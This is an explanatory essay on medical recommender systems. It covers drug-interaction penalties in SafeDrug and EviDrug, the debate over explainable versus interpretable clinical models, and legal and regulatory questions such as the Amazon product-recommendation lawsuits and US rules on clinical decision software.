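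Suppose two similar patients took drug A. One has a similarity of 0.9 and a result of 0.8, and the other has a similarity of 0.6 and a result of 0.3. The prediction for drug A is (0.72 + 0.18) ÷ 1.5 = 0.6. If the only patient who took drug B has a similarity of 0.5 and a result of 0.7, the prediction for drug B is 0.7 and it goes to the top of the list. As with the camping lantern, the prediction is based on one person who isn't very similar.

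The results depended heavily on the similarity measure. The simplest versions compared only past responses to drugs, so they couldn't help a patient who had never taken one. Others added information about the patient, such as age, diagnosis and other diseases, which brought the number of attributes to 159, many of them irrelevant. To address this, one version gave more weight to attributes that separate patients who respond differently to the same drug. Another learned a new measure of distance that moves patients with similar responses closer together and pushes the rest apart.

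The researchers tested each version on one patient at a time, using everyone else's records. Prediction error is the root-mean-square gap between predicted and actual results on the scale from 0 to 1. For each treatment that worked, the ranking score is 1 if the drug came first in the list, ½ if second, ⅓ if third and 0 if lower.

| How the software predicts or ranks | Prediction error | Ranking score |
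|---|---|---|
| Past responses, cosine similarity | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Past responses, straight-line distance | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Patient data added, all attributes equal | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Patient data added, attributes weighted | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Patient data added, learned distance | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Each drug's average result in all patients | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Most often prescribed drugs first | – | 0.15 |

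All the neighbour-based versions beat the two simple lists at the bottom. The top two rows also show that the version that best matches doctors' successful choices may not best predict results. Cosine similarity favours people who took the same drugs, which narrows the list to the drugs their doctors tended to choose. Straight-line distance depends more on how well those drugs worked.

The dataset was small, and scores varied a lot from patient to patient. The team also knew the result of only one drug for each consultation, so if the software recommended a different one, nobody could tell whether the patient would have done better on it.

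Because the predictions come from real patients, the screen can show a bar chart of each drug's predicted score and pie charts of what happened to the similar patients who took it. A patient who mainly wants to avoid side effects can compare the drugs on side effects alone. The version with the learned distance used only about ten similar consultations on average, few enough for a physician to look through. The charts accurately reflect the averaging, since they show the results that went into it. It is harder to explain why those ten patients count as similar, because the learned distance mixes the attributes together and they lose their medical meaning. The version with weighted attributes keeps that meaning but was somewhat less accurate.

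The safety limit is a set of rules applied after the ranking. They can mark or remove a drug for any of these reasons:

- it isn't approved for the diagnosis
- it is unsuitable because of another disease or a circumstance such as pregnancy
- it interacts with another drug
- the treatment guideline says to try something else first

The rules come from the German psoriasis guideline and drug directories, so they don't depend on how doctors at the clinic treated patients in the past. The team didn't evaluate the rules and left a clinical study of the whole system for later. *Acceptance of a digital therapy recommender system for psoriasis* (2023) reports that few of the dermatologists surveyed saw no added value in this kind of system. That is encouraging for its adoption, but it can't show that the rules work.

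### Predicting a whole prescription

Many hospital patients take ten or more drugs at once, and a drug that is reasonable alone may be dangerous in combination. Deep-learning medication recommenders therefore predict the whole prescription. This is multilabel classification, like predicting referrals for the care plan with 22 possible referrals, but with a label for each class of drug.

GAMENet, a neural network from 2019, is an early example. According to *Knowledge-based Biomedical Data Science 2019* (2019), it reads the diagnoses and procedures from a patient's successive visits and compares the result with a memory of past prescriptions. It also stores a network linking drugs that have severe drug-drug interactions, which are harmful or unwanted effects of taking two drugs together.

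Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *SafeDrug*, developed a successor that also uses the drugs' chemistry. They trained it on MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, keeping 6,350 patients with at least two visits. The software works in these steps:

1. It turns the diagnoses and procedures from all visits so far into a list of numbers that represents the patient.
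2. It represents each drug by its molecule, once as a whole and once as a set of chemical fragments that may be responsible for its effects.
3. It matches the patient with the drugs and gives each of 131 drug classes a probability between 0 and 1.
4. It recommends every class with a probability above 0.5.

Training adjusts the model to assign high probabilities to the drugs that doctors prescribed. The doctors sometimes prescribed interacting drugs together, so a model that imitated them perfectly would do the same. SafeDrug counters this with a second training goal.

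### How the interaction penalty works

The developers have a table that marks each pair of drug classes as interacting or not, with 448 interacting pairs. For every interacting pair, the software multiplies the two predicted probabilities, and the penalty is the sum of these products:

penalty = sum, over interacting pairs, of (probability of drug i × probability of drug j)

Suppose two interacting drugs have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. They add 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the penalty. If training lowers the second probability to 0.2, they add only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the second drug drops off the list because it is below 0.5. (The formula in the paper counts each pair in both orders, which doubles every figure and changes nothing else.)

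Cutting the second drug's probability by 0.1 reduces the penalty by 0.09, while the same cut to the first reduces it by 0.08, so the penalty has a slightly stronger effect on the drug to which the model gave the lower probability. The other training goal pushes both probabilities back up if doctors gave both drugs to patients like this one.

A setting called β decides which goal matters more:

total training error = β × prediction error + (1 − β) × penalty

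The developer chooses an acceptable interaction rate, which is the share of drug pairs in a prescription that interact. When the model's rate is at or below that limit, β is 1 and the penalty has no effect. Above the limit, β falls in proportion to the excess. For example, if the limit is 6% and β is set to reach 0 at 11%, a rate of 8% gives a β of 0.6.

Yang and colleagues measured accuracy as overlap, the number of drugs on both the recommended and the actual prescription divided by the number on either. Two lists of ten drugs that share seven have an overlap of 7/13, or 0.54. In the doctors' own prescriptions, 8.08% of drug pairs interacted.

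| Model | Interaction rate (doctors: 8.08%) | Overlap with doctors' prescriptions | Drugs per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMENet | 8.64% | 0.507 | 27.2 |
| SafeDrug, limit 8% | 7.22% | 0.525 | 20.8 |
| SafeDrug, limit 6% | 5.89% | 0.521 | 19.9 |
| SafeDrug, limit 4% | 3.81% | 0.508 | 18.9 |
| SafeDrug, limit 2% | 2.54% | 0.474 | 17.6 |
| SafeDrug, limit 0% | 0.73% | 0.420 | 13.8 |

GAMENet's prescriptions had a higher interaction rate than the doctors', even though its target was 5%. SafeDrug, with a 6% limit, had a much lower rate than the doctors' and was slightly more accurate than GAMENet, which supports the idea that a safety limit needn't reduce accuracy much. But at SafeDrug's rate of 5.89%, a list of 20 drugs would still have about 11 interacting pairs out of 190.

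The overlap falls considerably when the limit is set below about 4%. Lowering the limit from 6% to 0% removes six drugs per visit and cuts the overlap from 0.521 to 0.420. The overlap measures only agreement with the doctor, so it can't be used to tell whether patients needed those six drugs.

Swapping a drug is better than dropping it if the patient needs treatment. *DNMDR* (2025) describes a later model trained on the same hospital's records. In one example, a doctor had combined a potassium supplement with a blood pressure drug that can interact with it, and the model proposed a different class of blood pressure drug. The interaction table can't show whether the new drug suited the patient.

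### A successor that reuses the older methods

*Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (Li, Pan and Qi, 2026) presents EviDrug, which combines a neural network with both of the simpler ideas above. EviDrug looks up similar visits by other patients, as the psoriasis system does, and counts how often each drug accompanies each diagnosis, as OrderRex does.

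The model first estimates each drug's probability from the patient's own record. It then mixes in the similar visits:

mixed probability = (own estimate + s × share of similar visits with the drug) ÷ (1 + s)

The model sets s, the strength of this evidence, between 0 and 4 for each patient and drug. It also weights the visits separately for each drug, so one past patient can be strong evidence for an antibiotic but weak evidence for a painkiller. For example, if the probability from the patient's own record is 0.3, the weighted share is 0.8, and s is 1, the mixed probability is 0.55.

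After EviDrug considers the candidate drugs together, it applies a final correction that uses the counts. This is also the part of the model that learns to avoid interactions. The correction can multiply or divide a drug's odds (its probability divided by one minus that probability) by at most about 7.4. Because EviDrug recommends drugs with a probability of at least 0.3, the correction can't remove a drug whose probability was already above about 0.76. If two interacting drugs both start above that level, both stay on the list. The correction therefore lowers the number of interactions across many patients but can't guarantee that a particular one is avoided.

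EviDrug's penalty uses the interaction rate, whereas SafeDrug's uses a sum. After each pass through the training data, the software measures the rate in its actual recommendations. It strengthens the penalty if the rate is above a target, set at 90% of the starting value, and weakens it if the rate is below. Unlike a sum, the rate can fall when the model adds drugs that don't interact with the others. For example, with five drugs and one interacting pair, the rate is 1 in 10. Adding a sixth drug that interacts with none of them lowers the rate to 1 in 15, although the dangerous pair is still there.

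To guard against both problems, Li and colleagues consider only versions whose accuracy has hardly fallen and whose average number of drugs has changed by no more than 10%. From these, they choose the one with the fewest interactions. They compared this final version with twelve earlier methods on three sets of hospital records. Each cell below gives the overlap with doctors' prescriptions, followed by the interaction rate.

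| Records | GAMENet | SafeDrug | EviDrug |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV (86,670 patients) | 0.419; 6.84% | 0.407; 5.67% | 0.499; 5.22% |
| NWICU (12,492 patients) | 0.352; 12.16% | 0.310; 8.02% | 0.452; 10.43% |
| SICdb (3,898 patients) | 0.441; 13.56% | 0.396; 5.83% | 0.495; 11.81% |

EviDrug was the most accurate method on all three datasets. It also had the lowest interaction rate on MIMIC-IV, but on SICdb its rate was twice SafeDrug's. The doctors' rate of 8.08% comes from the older MIMIC-III data and can't be fairly compared with these rates, because the hospitals and drug lists differ.

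A cleaner test of the penalty compares EviDrug with a copy that had the same amount of extra training but no penalty. The penalty cut the interaction rate from 5.74% to 5.22% on MIMIC-IV, from 11.27% to 10.43% on NWICU and from 12.60% to 11.81% on SICdb, with almost no loss of accuracy. These relative reductions of 6% to 9% are in line with the modest target.

The team also tested the model with parts removed one at a time, and accuracy fell most on all three datasets without the patient's history. This fits the comparison with shopping, where past purchases help predict the next one. But a model that relies on history may keep recommending a drug that should have been stopped.

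### What a pairwise penalty misses

A prescription can be wrong even when none of its drugs interact. SafeDrug and EviDrug predict only whether a patient gets a class of drug, so they can't distinguish a normal dose from a tenfold overdose. The interaction penalty is also zero for any drug taken alone, even penicillin for someone with a penicillin allergy. A diagnosis of kidney disease can affect the predictions if doctors in the records avoided certain drugs for such patients, but neither model receives the blood test that shows how well the kidneys are working today. Since an empty prescription has no interactions, the penalty also doesn't discourage leaving out a drug that the patient needs.

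EviDrug uses a crude yes-or-no table of interacting drug classes, converted from a list of interacting drugs. A class can contain many drugs, so the table may flag a safe pair because two other members of the same classes interact. The table also doesn't record how severe an interaction is or whether a doctor could manage it with monitoring.

Supporters of this view can answer that the penalty was never meant to be the only limit. The psoriasis system shows how to add rules about pregnancy, other diseases and treatment order without changing the recommender. A hospital could add an allergy rule in the same way, if its records list the patient's allergies. This argument seems right for hazards an expert can write down as rules, though someone has to test each rule and keep it up to date.

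Dose checks are harder to add because the recommender doesn't propose a dose, so they have to wait until the doctor writes the prescription. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) describes two machine-learning systems that check prescriptions at that point. MedAware flags unusual doses and mismatches between drug and diagnosis. In a hospital ward, it raised alerts on 0.4% of prescriptions, and doctors accepted 43% of the alerts. MedGuard flags drugs that don't fit the recorded diagnoses. It raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts, either adding a missing diagnosis or changing the prescription. By comparison, doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of older rule-based alerts. Records can therefore help catch some of what the penalty misses, though an accepted alert doesn't prove that a patient avoided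 harm.

Safety limits also do little about drugs that are safe but pointless. In *Drug Recommendation from Diagnosis Codes*, physicians agreed with an average of 47.5% of the drugs that software recommended from diagnosis codes. They complained about painkillers and diuretics that didn't seem relevant, and the researchers thought this could still happen with a drug interaction database added.

EviDrug's size limit only partly addresses the problem of omitted drugs. It applies to the average number of drugs, so one patient can lose an essential drug while another gains an unnecessary one. Recommenders may help with omissions, since a list of what doctors usually order in similar cases can remind a physician of something forgotten, which a filter that only removes items can't do. To test whether the reminders work, a trial would have to count the necessary orders that physicians missed with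 and without the suggestions.

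## The view that proof of benefit matters more than explanation

Before any hospital relies on a recommender, some people want a trial to test whether patients do better when clinicians use it. If patients do, supporters of this view will accept a model that nobody can follow. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote calls this approach to opaque medical software reliabilism. The two competing approaches are adding explanations to an opaque model afterwards and building a model that people can read in the first place.

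### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors treated pain with aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades to stabilise mood, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases, good evidence that patients improved was enough for doctors to use the drug.

Doctors have also relied on convincing theories that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they thought this made the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that it did not. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because the treated group had more lung cancer and more deaths than the control group.

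Doctors' reasoning is often opaque too. A doctor choosing a drug for an 80-year-old with three other diseases usually has to go beyond the evidence from clinical trials and rely on experience that is hard to put into words. If a hospital rejects a more accurate model because nobody can understand how it works, some patients will have a missed diagnosis or an unnecessary test as a result.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues compare medical AI with approved drugs. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug, but they trust it because a regulator and other experts have examined the evidence. But the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most medical AI devices for being substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. Babic and colleagues want well-designed trials for at least some higher-risk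 devices.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a good trial result for a recommender may not last as long, or apply in as many hospitals, as one for a drug. A tablet is the same in every hospital, but a recommender depends on local records and habits. OrderRex's counts went out of date within a few years at a single hospital.

### A plausible explanation that is wrong

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that, for decisions about individual patients, current post hoc explanation methods are unlikely to earn the trust of staff, make decisions transparent or reduce bias. Many people hope that explanations will do all three and so make an opaque model acceptable.

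This is partly because, as Babic and colleagues describe it, the explanation program searches for a simple function whose outputs resemble the opaque model's, often only for cases similar to the patient's. Many different functions can give nearly the same outputs.

Suppose an opaque recommender refers people to a physiotherapist whenever they take eight or more drugs. Of 1,000 patients, 400 take that many, and 380 of those 400 walk slowly. Only 30 of the other 600 do. A program that explains the referrals uses only assessment scores, which include walking speed, because nurses find them easier to read than drug lists. It finds the rule "refer people who walk slowly", which gives the same result as the recommender for 380 + 570 = 950 patients, or 95%.

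A nurse sees a woman who takes nine drugs and walks slowly. The screen lists slow walking as the reason for her referral, which is plausible but wrong, because the recommendation depends on how many drugs she takes. If her doctor stops two of them, the recommendation will disappear even though she walks no faster. A man who walks just as slowly but takes three drugs will not be referred. The 95% agreement doesn't reveal this problem because it compares the two programs' answers, not how they reached them.

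Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. They also point out that a tiny change to the input, such as altering a few pixels in an image, can produce a very different explanation.

Explanations can also differ between models that predict about equally well. In *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) used SHAP, a popular post hoc method that assigns each input a share of a model's prediction. On a task involving cardiac amyloidosis, a heart disease, they compared one model's 20 most important inputs with those of several others. Each of the other lists typically shared seven to ten inputs with the first. Each list could be right about its own model, but neither list in a pair would justify a doctor in treating its inputs as the causes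 of the disease.

Some researchers still defend these methods, including Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. But the objection is hard to answer for a single patient unless someone can check the explanation against the model's calculation.

### Rudin's reply

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, accepts this criticism but concludes instead that we should use models people can read directly. She argues that if an explanation matched the opaque model perfectly, there would be no need for the opaque model. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and the user can't tell which.

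She adds a practical reason that applies well to care planning, which is that professionals often know things that aren't in the data. A nurse may know, for example, that a patient's husband has just died. If the model is readable, the nurse can see whether living alone already counts towards the recommendation, and adjust for it if not. With an opaque score, the nurse can only guess how much to adjust.

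Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version of the proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She concedes that interpretable models can take more computing and expert time to build, but argues that a flawed model costs more.

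Babic and colleagues are closer to Rudin than their title suggests. They mainly criticize post hoc explanation, and they would require an interpretable model for some decisions, such as allocating scarce dialysis machines based on predicted kidney damage. In those cases they would give up some accuracy for fairness. For diagnosis and treatment, they would choose the opaque model whenever it is more accurate.

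### Why the data made asthma look safe

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s research project on pneumonia. The software was meant to predict each patient's risk of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs. (AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5.) The team still chose logistic regression because it judged the network too risky to use on patients.

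*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. Another program in the project produced readable rules, including one that linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. The inputs didn't include intensive care, so the models linked the good results to asthma instead. If a hospital had used such a model to decide who could go home, it would have taken away the care that was keeping these patients alive.

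An accuracy score couldn't have revealed the problem because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and what happened, counting a death as 1 and a survival as 0. Lower is better. For the asthma patients in the test data, the scores are:

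- predicting 5%: 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475
- predicting 20%: 0.05 × 0.80² + 0.95 × 0.20² = 0.07

A doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs the 20% figure, but the test favours the 5%.

The researchers knew how to remove the asthma error from the network, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what other errors it contained. For example, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

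Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a model of this form:

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

The odds are the probability of death divided by the probability of survival, and each f is a curve or table that the software learns from the data. The model has 46 terms for single inputs and ten for pairs of inputs, and a doctor can view each as a chart. The terms are added together, and each added point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which would raise a 10% risk to 23%.

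The asthma error appeared again. The charts also showed lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because they too had received earlier or more aggressive care. Nobody had noticed these two patterns in the 1990s. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract of a talk on this work, reports that the researchers believe the old network had learned similar errors about chest pain and heart disease. The rule-based program had no rules about either, so nothing alerted the researchers. In the newer model, an expert can delete a misleading term or redraw its chart.

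Supporters of testing reply that the network correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that the mistake was to use that prediction to decide who should get the usual care. They would approve a model only for the decision it has been tested on. This diagnosis seems right, but a trial might reveal the error only after some asthma patients had gone home, while reading the charts takes an afternoon and puts nobody at risk.

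Reading a model also has limits. Doctors spotted the asthma term because it contradicted what they knew, but they could easily miss an error that looked sensible. Caruana and colleagues also warn that the charts show correlations, not causes. One chart shows a small jump in risk at about age 67, which might reflect retirement, a change of insurance or an accident of the data. Their second model, for predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms. Nobody is likely to study them all, although a doctor can look at the few that matter most for a particular patient.

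### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

If readable models are as accurate as opaque ones, a hospital gives up little by choosing a readable one, and can still test it in a trial. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning on clinical predictions. The typical study had 1,250 patients and 19 inputs. The average difference in performance was zero in the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, while machine learning performed better in the 137 with a high risk. The most common problem was an unclear or faulty test procedure, such as including the test patients' data when choosing the inputs.

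The review measured differences on a transformed scale, ln(AUC ÷ (1 − AUC)). If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.80, the biased comparisons imply an AUC of about 0.85 for machine learning. The fairer ones imply 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 0.83, which doesn't rule out a difference that would matter to patients. The review also counted single decision trees as machine learning. Trees can be easy to read and did worse than the other machine learning methods, so the comparison isn't exactly between readable and opaque models.

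Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They used 442,067 people's answers to a US health survey to test how well ten models predicted who had ever had a heart attack. One model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up charts much like the pneumonia model. With all the inputs, every model had an AUC of about 0.89. Two of the inputs, a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, often come after a heart attack and partly reveal the answer. Without them, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, and the best and worst models differed by only 0.0045, so the choice of inputs mattered about ten times as much as the choice of model.

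The explainable boosting machine detected 75% of the women who had had a heart attack and 89% of the men. The researchers could see how sex interacted with age, general health and smoking in the model. They cut the gap to about one percentage point by editing those interaction terms and adjusting the baselines for men and women. Setting separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, even for an opaque model, so readability helped to explain the unfairness but wasn't essential for fixing it.

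*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) also found that the explainable boosting machine matched the best opaque models across 40 datasets, 16 of them synthetic. More compact rule-based models scored slightly lower, by 0.006 to 0.014 on average. This fits Polygrid's results, where models small enough to read easily were sometimes less accurate.

The newest opaque alternatives to readable models are foundation models for tables, which are large neural networks trained in advance, often on artificial tables. A hospital gives the model past records along with a new patient's data, and it makes a prediction without further training. Shaktah and colleagues tested one of these, TabPFN, on 12 clinical tasks with between 788 and 139,528 patients. It did better than the best older model on two tasks and worse on ten, mostly by less than 0.02. The models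 that outperformed it were nearly all large collections of decision trees, which are also opaque. The result is therefore evidence against replacing one opaque model with another, but it doesn't show how a readable model would have done.

Later foundation models may be stronger. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) report that one such model, TabFM, beat well-tuned tree models on a large collection of mostly non-clinical datasets. It still beat them after half of its layers were replaced with a simple linear calculation, which suggests that most tables don't need such deep networks.

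Results vary more among studies of single diseases. In *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making*, which studied adults taking HIV drugs, logistic regression did slightly better than the more complex models. *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model* found the reverse for acute kidney injury, where TabPFN did best, tree models were close behind and linear models scored lower. The gap was wider in *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson’s disease using TabPFN*, though its small sample makes the figures uncertain.

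The table compares the AUC of the best readable and the best opaque model in five of these tests.

| Prediction | Best readable model | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.858 | about 0.86 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Past heart attack, from survey answers | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| Average of 40 datasets, 16 of them synthetic | 0.919 | 0.917 |
| Cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease | 0.728 | 0.822 |

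Of the five studies, only the Parkinson's study had no model built from charts. Its readable model was plain logistic regression, and a more flexible one might have narrowed the gap.

### Where the trade-off is real

Rudin's claim that the trade-off is a myth applies best to tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, blood pressure or a mobility score. Babic and colleagues agree that complex models may gain little on such tables, but they expect real losses from avoiding them with images and genetic sequences, where each patient has thousands or millions of measurements that mean little individually. Christodoulou and colleagues left such data out of their review, so their finding of no difference doesn't extend to images or genetic sequences.

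In gene activity data, the performance lost by using a simpler model can be large on one task and absent on another. *RAD-TFM* (2026) reports that logistic regression scored 0.711 and TabPFN 0.986 at recognising samples from the omentum, a layer of fatty tissue in the abdomen. At telling colon samples from uterus samples, logistic regression scored 0.967 and TabPFN 0.962.

High scores on this kind of data need careful checking. *Prediction models for progression and outcomes in degenerative cervical myelopathy*, a review of models for a disease of the spinal cord in the neck, describes a logistic regression with three inputs and an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77. Researchers had confirmed that model's performance on patients from elsewhere. Machine learning models reached AUCs as high as 0.93, but none had passed such a test, and one used 1,032 measurements from scans.

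Opaque image models can also fail in ways that are hard to see. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that was responding to the word "portable" on the image, which identified the type of machine, not anything about the patient's body. She argues that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. That is a more modest goal than a model a nurse can follow from start to finish.

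A recommender that plans care from a few assessment scores is therefore likely to lose little accuracy by being readable, as long as its designers don't insist on a very small model. It is less clear how much accuracy drug recommenders like SafeDrug and EviDrug would lose, because they use a patient's history to choose among many drugs at once, and most of the comparisons above test models that predict a single yes-or-no outcome.

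## The view that requirements should follow risk, not sector

Some people think the requirements for each kind of recommendation should depend on how badly it could hurt someone and whether the recipient could tell it was wrong, rather than on whether it belongs to healthcare or e-commerce. A drug recommender would still face strict checks, because a wrong drug can injure a patient no matter who runs the software.

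### What health recommenders suggest

Much of the published work on health recommenders concerns fairly mild advice. *Do recommender systems function in the health domain*, the 2020 review by Su and colleagues, lists 38 papers, of which 21 are about diet, three are about exercise and 11 are about medical matters. The other three are about recommending educational websites, messages for smokers and tips for better sleep. The review included only papers that were recent or had more than 50 citations, so these numbers may not match the whole field.

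Nine of the 21 diet systems are designed to find food that people will like, which Su and colleagues compare to Amazon's product recommendations. The other 12 add nutritional or medical limits. For example, the developers of one system for people with diabetes grouped 290 Thai dishes by 18 nutritional values and, with a nutritionist's advice, labelled each dish normal, limited or avoidable. The system suggests similar dishes but leaves out the avoidable ones.

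Medical recommenders vary widely in risk. One suggests insulin doses to people with type 1 diabetes, and another recommends doctors based on Yelp reviews. An insulin overdose can kill, whereas a patient who dislikes a doctor can usually find another. A single rule for all medical recommenders would be either too strict for the doctor recommender or too lax for the insulin one.

Su and colleagues think researchers have concentrated on diet because its risks seem lowest. They call this a compromise between the difficulty of health decisions and what is realistic.

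*Health Recommender Systems: Systematic Review* (De Croon et al., 2021) found a similar pattern in 73 systems for people without medical training. Twenty-six covered nutrition, 24 covered lifestyle and 23 covered general health information, while only nine dealt with specific health conditions. Some systems belong to more than one group. The review excluded tools for professionals, so it can't show what share of all health recommenders is clinical.

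Seven of the 73 explained their recommendations to users. One told people that spaghetti squash is high in fibre and that they could eat more fibre. Another recommended a walk near a particular road and reported how often the user had walked there. Explanations like these mostly encourage people to follow the advice, but a nurse also needs an explanation to help her reject the advice.

De Lima and colleagues reviewed 40 recommenders for older people, looking for two of the features they consider important in clinical care. Thirteen of the systems used standardised assessments. Six gave explanations, which were faithful in four cases. The systems mostly suggested things like music, safe walking routes, local services, games and diet plans, and one suggested ways to save energy at home.

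The team thinks most of this advice probably can't do much harm. The software usually shows it directly to older people, who have enough experience to judge whether it suits them and can ignore it if it doesn't. The review's categories support this view if one sorts the systems by who receives the advice.

| Who receives the recommendation | Systems | With explanations | With faithful explanations |
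|---|---|---|---|
| Older people themselves | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Care professionals or nursing home staff | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Explanations were much more common in systems for professionals, though ten systems are too few for a firm conclusion. Developers don't always match safeguards to the risk. One of the ten systems recommends prescriptions to doctors and doesn't seem to explain them.

A small safeguard may be enough for mild advice. One system in the review by De Croon and colleagues stops suggesting outdoor activities after dark. This rule addresses an obvious danger of recommending walks, and the developers didn't need a validated questionnaire or a readable model to write it.

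### When a shop's suggestions are dangerous

Shops can also contribute to grave harm. Families in the United States have sued Amazon because relatives died by suicide after buying a toxic chemical on its site. Halverson (2026), in *WA Supreme Court rules lawsuit against Amazon ‘suicide kits’ can proceed*, counts at least ten lawsuits since 2022, over deaths in 28 families. The families object to the recommender as well as the sale, alleging that the "frequently bought together" feature suggested the chemical along with other products that could help in a suicide.

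On 19 February 2026, the Washington Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the first of these lawsuits could go ahead. It held that Amazon has a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid the foreseeable harm of selling the chemical, and that a jury should decide whether suicide was foreseeable. Amazon disagrees with the ruling. It says the product was never meant for direct consumption and that people can misuse many products. It has restricted sales of the chemical.

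In March, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached a similar result in *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026). It revived a suit by two other families, although the ruling sets no precedent. The judges concluded that Washington law doesn't require the families to show that the product was defective. They also held that a seller may still have a duty of care even if a buyer misuses a product or its danger is obvious. This matters for recommenders because a combination of products can be dangerous even if each one is exactly as described.

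Neither court has decided that Amazon is liable, and the Ninth Circuit expressly took no view on whether the claims would succeed. Courts elsewhere may disagree with the Washington approach. In December 2026, Fisher reported in Legal Newsline on an Alabama ruling that families can't sue a company there that once sold the same chemical.

In a separate opinion that addressed the recommender directly, Washington Chief Justice Steven González wrote that he saw no difference between marketing these products together online and putting them together on a shelf. He added that if the families prove what they allege, a jury could find that Amazon's conduct was reckless or intentional. Other courts don't have to follow a separate opinion, but González rejected the idea that a shop is less responsible for a suggestion because an algorithm made it.

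An invented example shows how an algorithm could produce such a suggestion without anyone intending it. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a shop's customers buys product B, but 1 in 20 of the people who buy product A also buys B. Product B is then 500 times as common among buyers of A as among all customers. A method that looks for unusually common combinations, like OrderRex's second list, would rank B near the top for anyone viewing A. The sales data don't record why people buy the two together, so the shop would suggest the combination to other customers even if some people bought it for a dangerous purpose.

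A shop with a million products has about 500 billion possible pairs, too many for staff to check. They could instead list the hazardous products, perhaps a few thousand, and stop the recommender from promoting them or combining them with anything. The safety rules in the psoriasis system work the same way, removing unsuitable drugs regardless of their ranking. The shop would lose some sales from customers with ordinary reasons for buying the listed products.

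Rules about products can't take account of who is buying. EPIC's *Washington Supreme Court Allows “Suicide Kit” Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* (2026) describes a brief the privacy group filed in the case. The brief argued that Amazon collects so much customer data that it can't claim to have no way of knowing when vulnerable people are viewing products like those in the lawsuit. But a shop that looks for signs of distress would have to make even more sensitive guesses about its customers. A ban on recommending certain products avoids that problem because it applies to everyone.

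The federal case now moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. According to EPIC, the lower court can then examine whether Amazon had a duty to these users, breached it and caused the deaths.

### United States law asks who can check the advice

Lawmakers have already had to decide which health software needs the strictest rules. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device and may have to review it before it goes on sale. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, traces the exemption to the 21st Century Cures Act.

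The statute has four conditions, and software must meet all of them:

1. Its purpose isn't to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a device that tests samples such as blood, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, about a patient or more generally, such as studies and guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
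4. Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them when making a decision about a patient.

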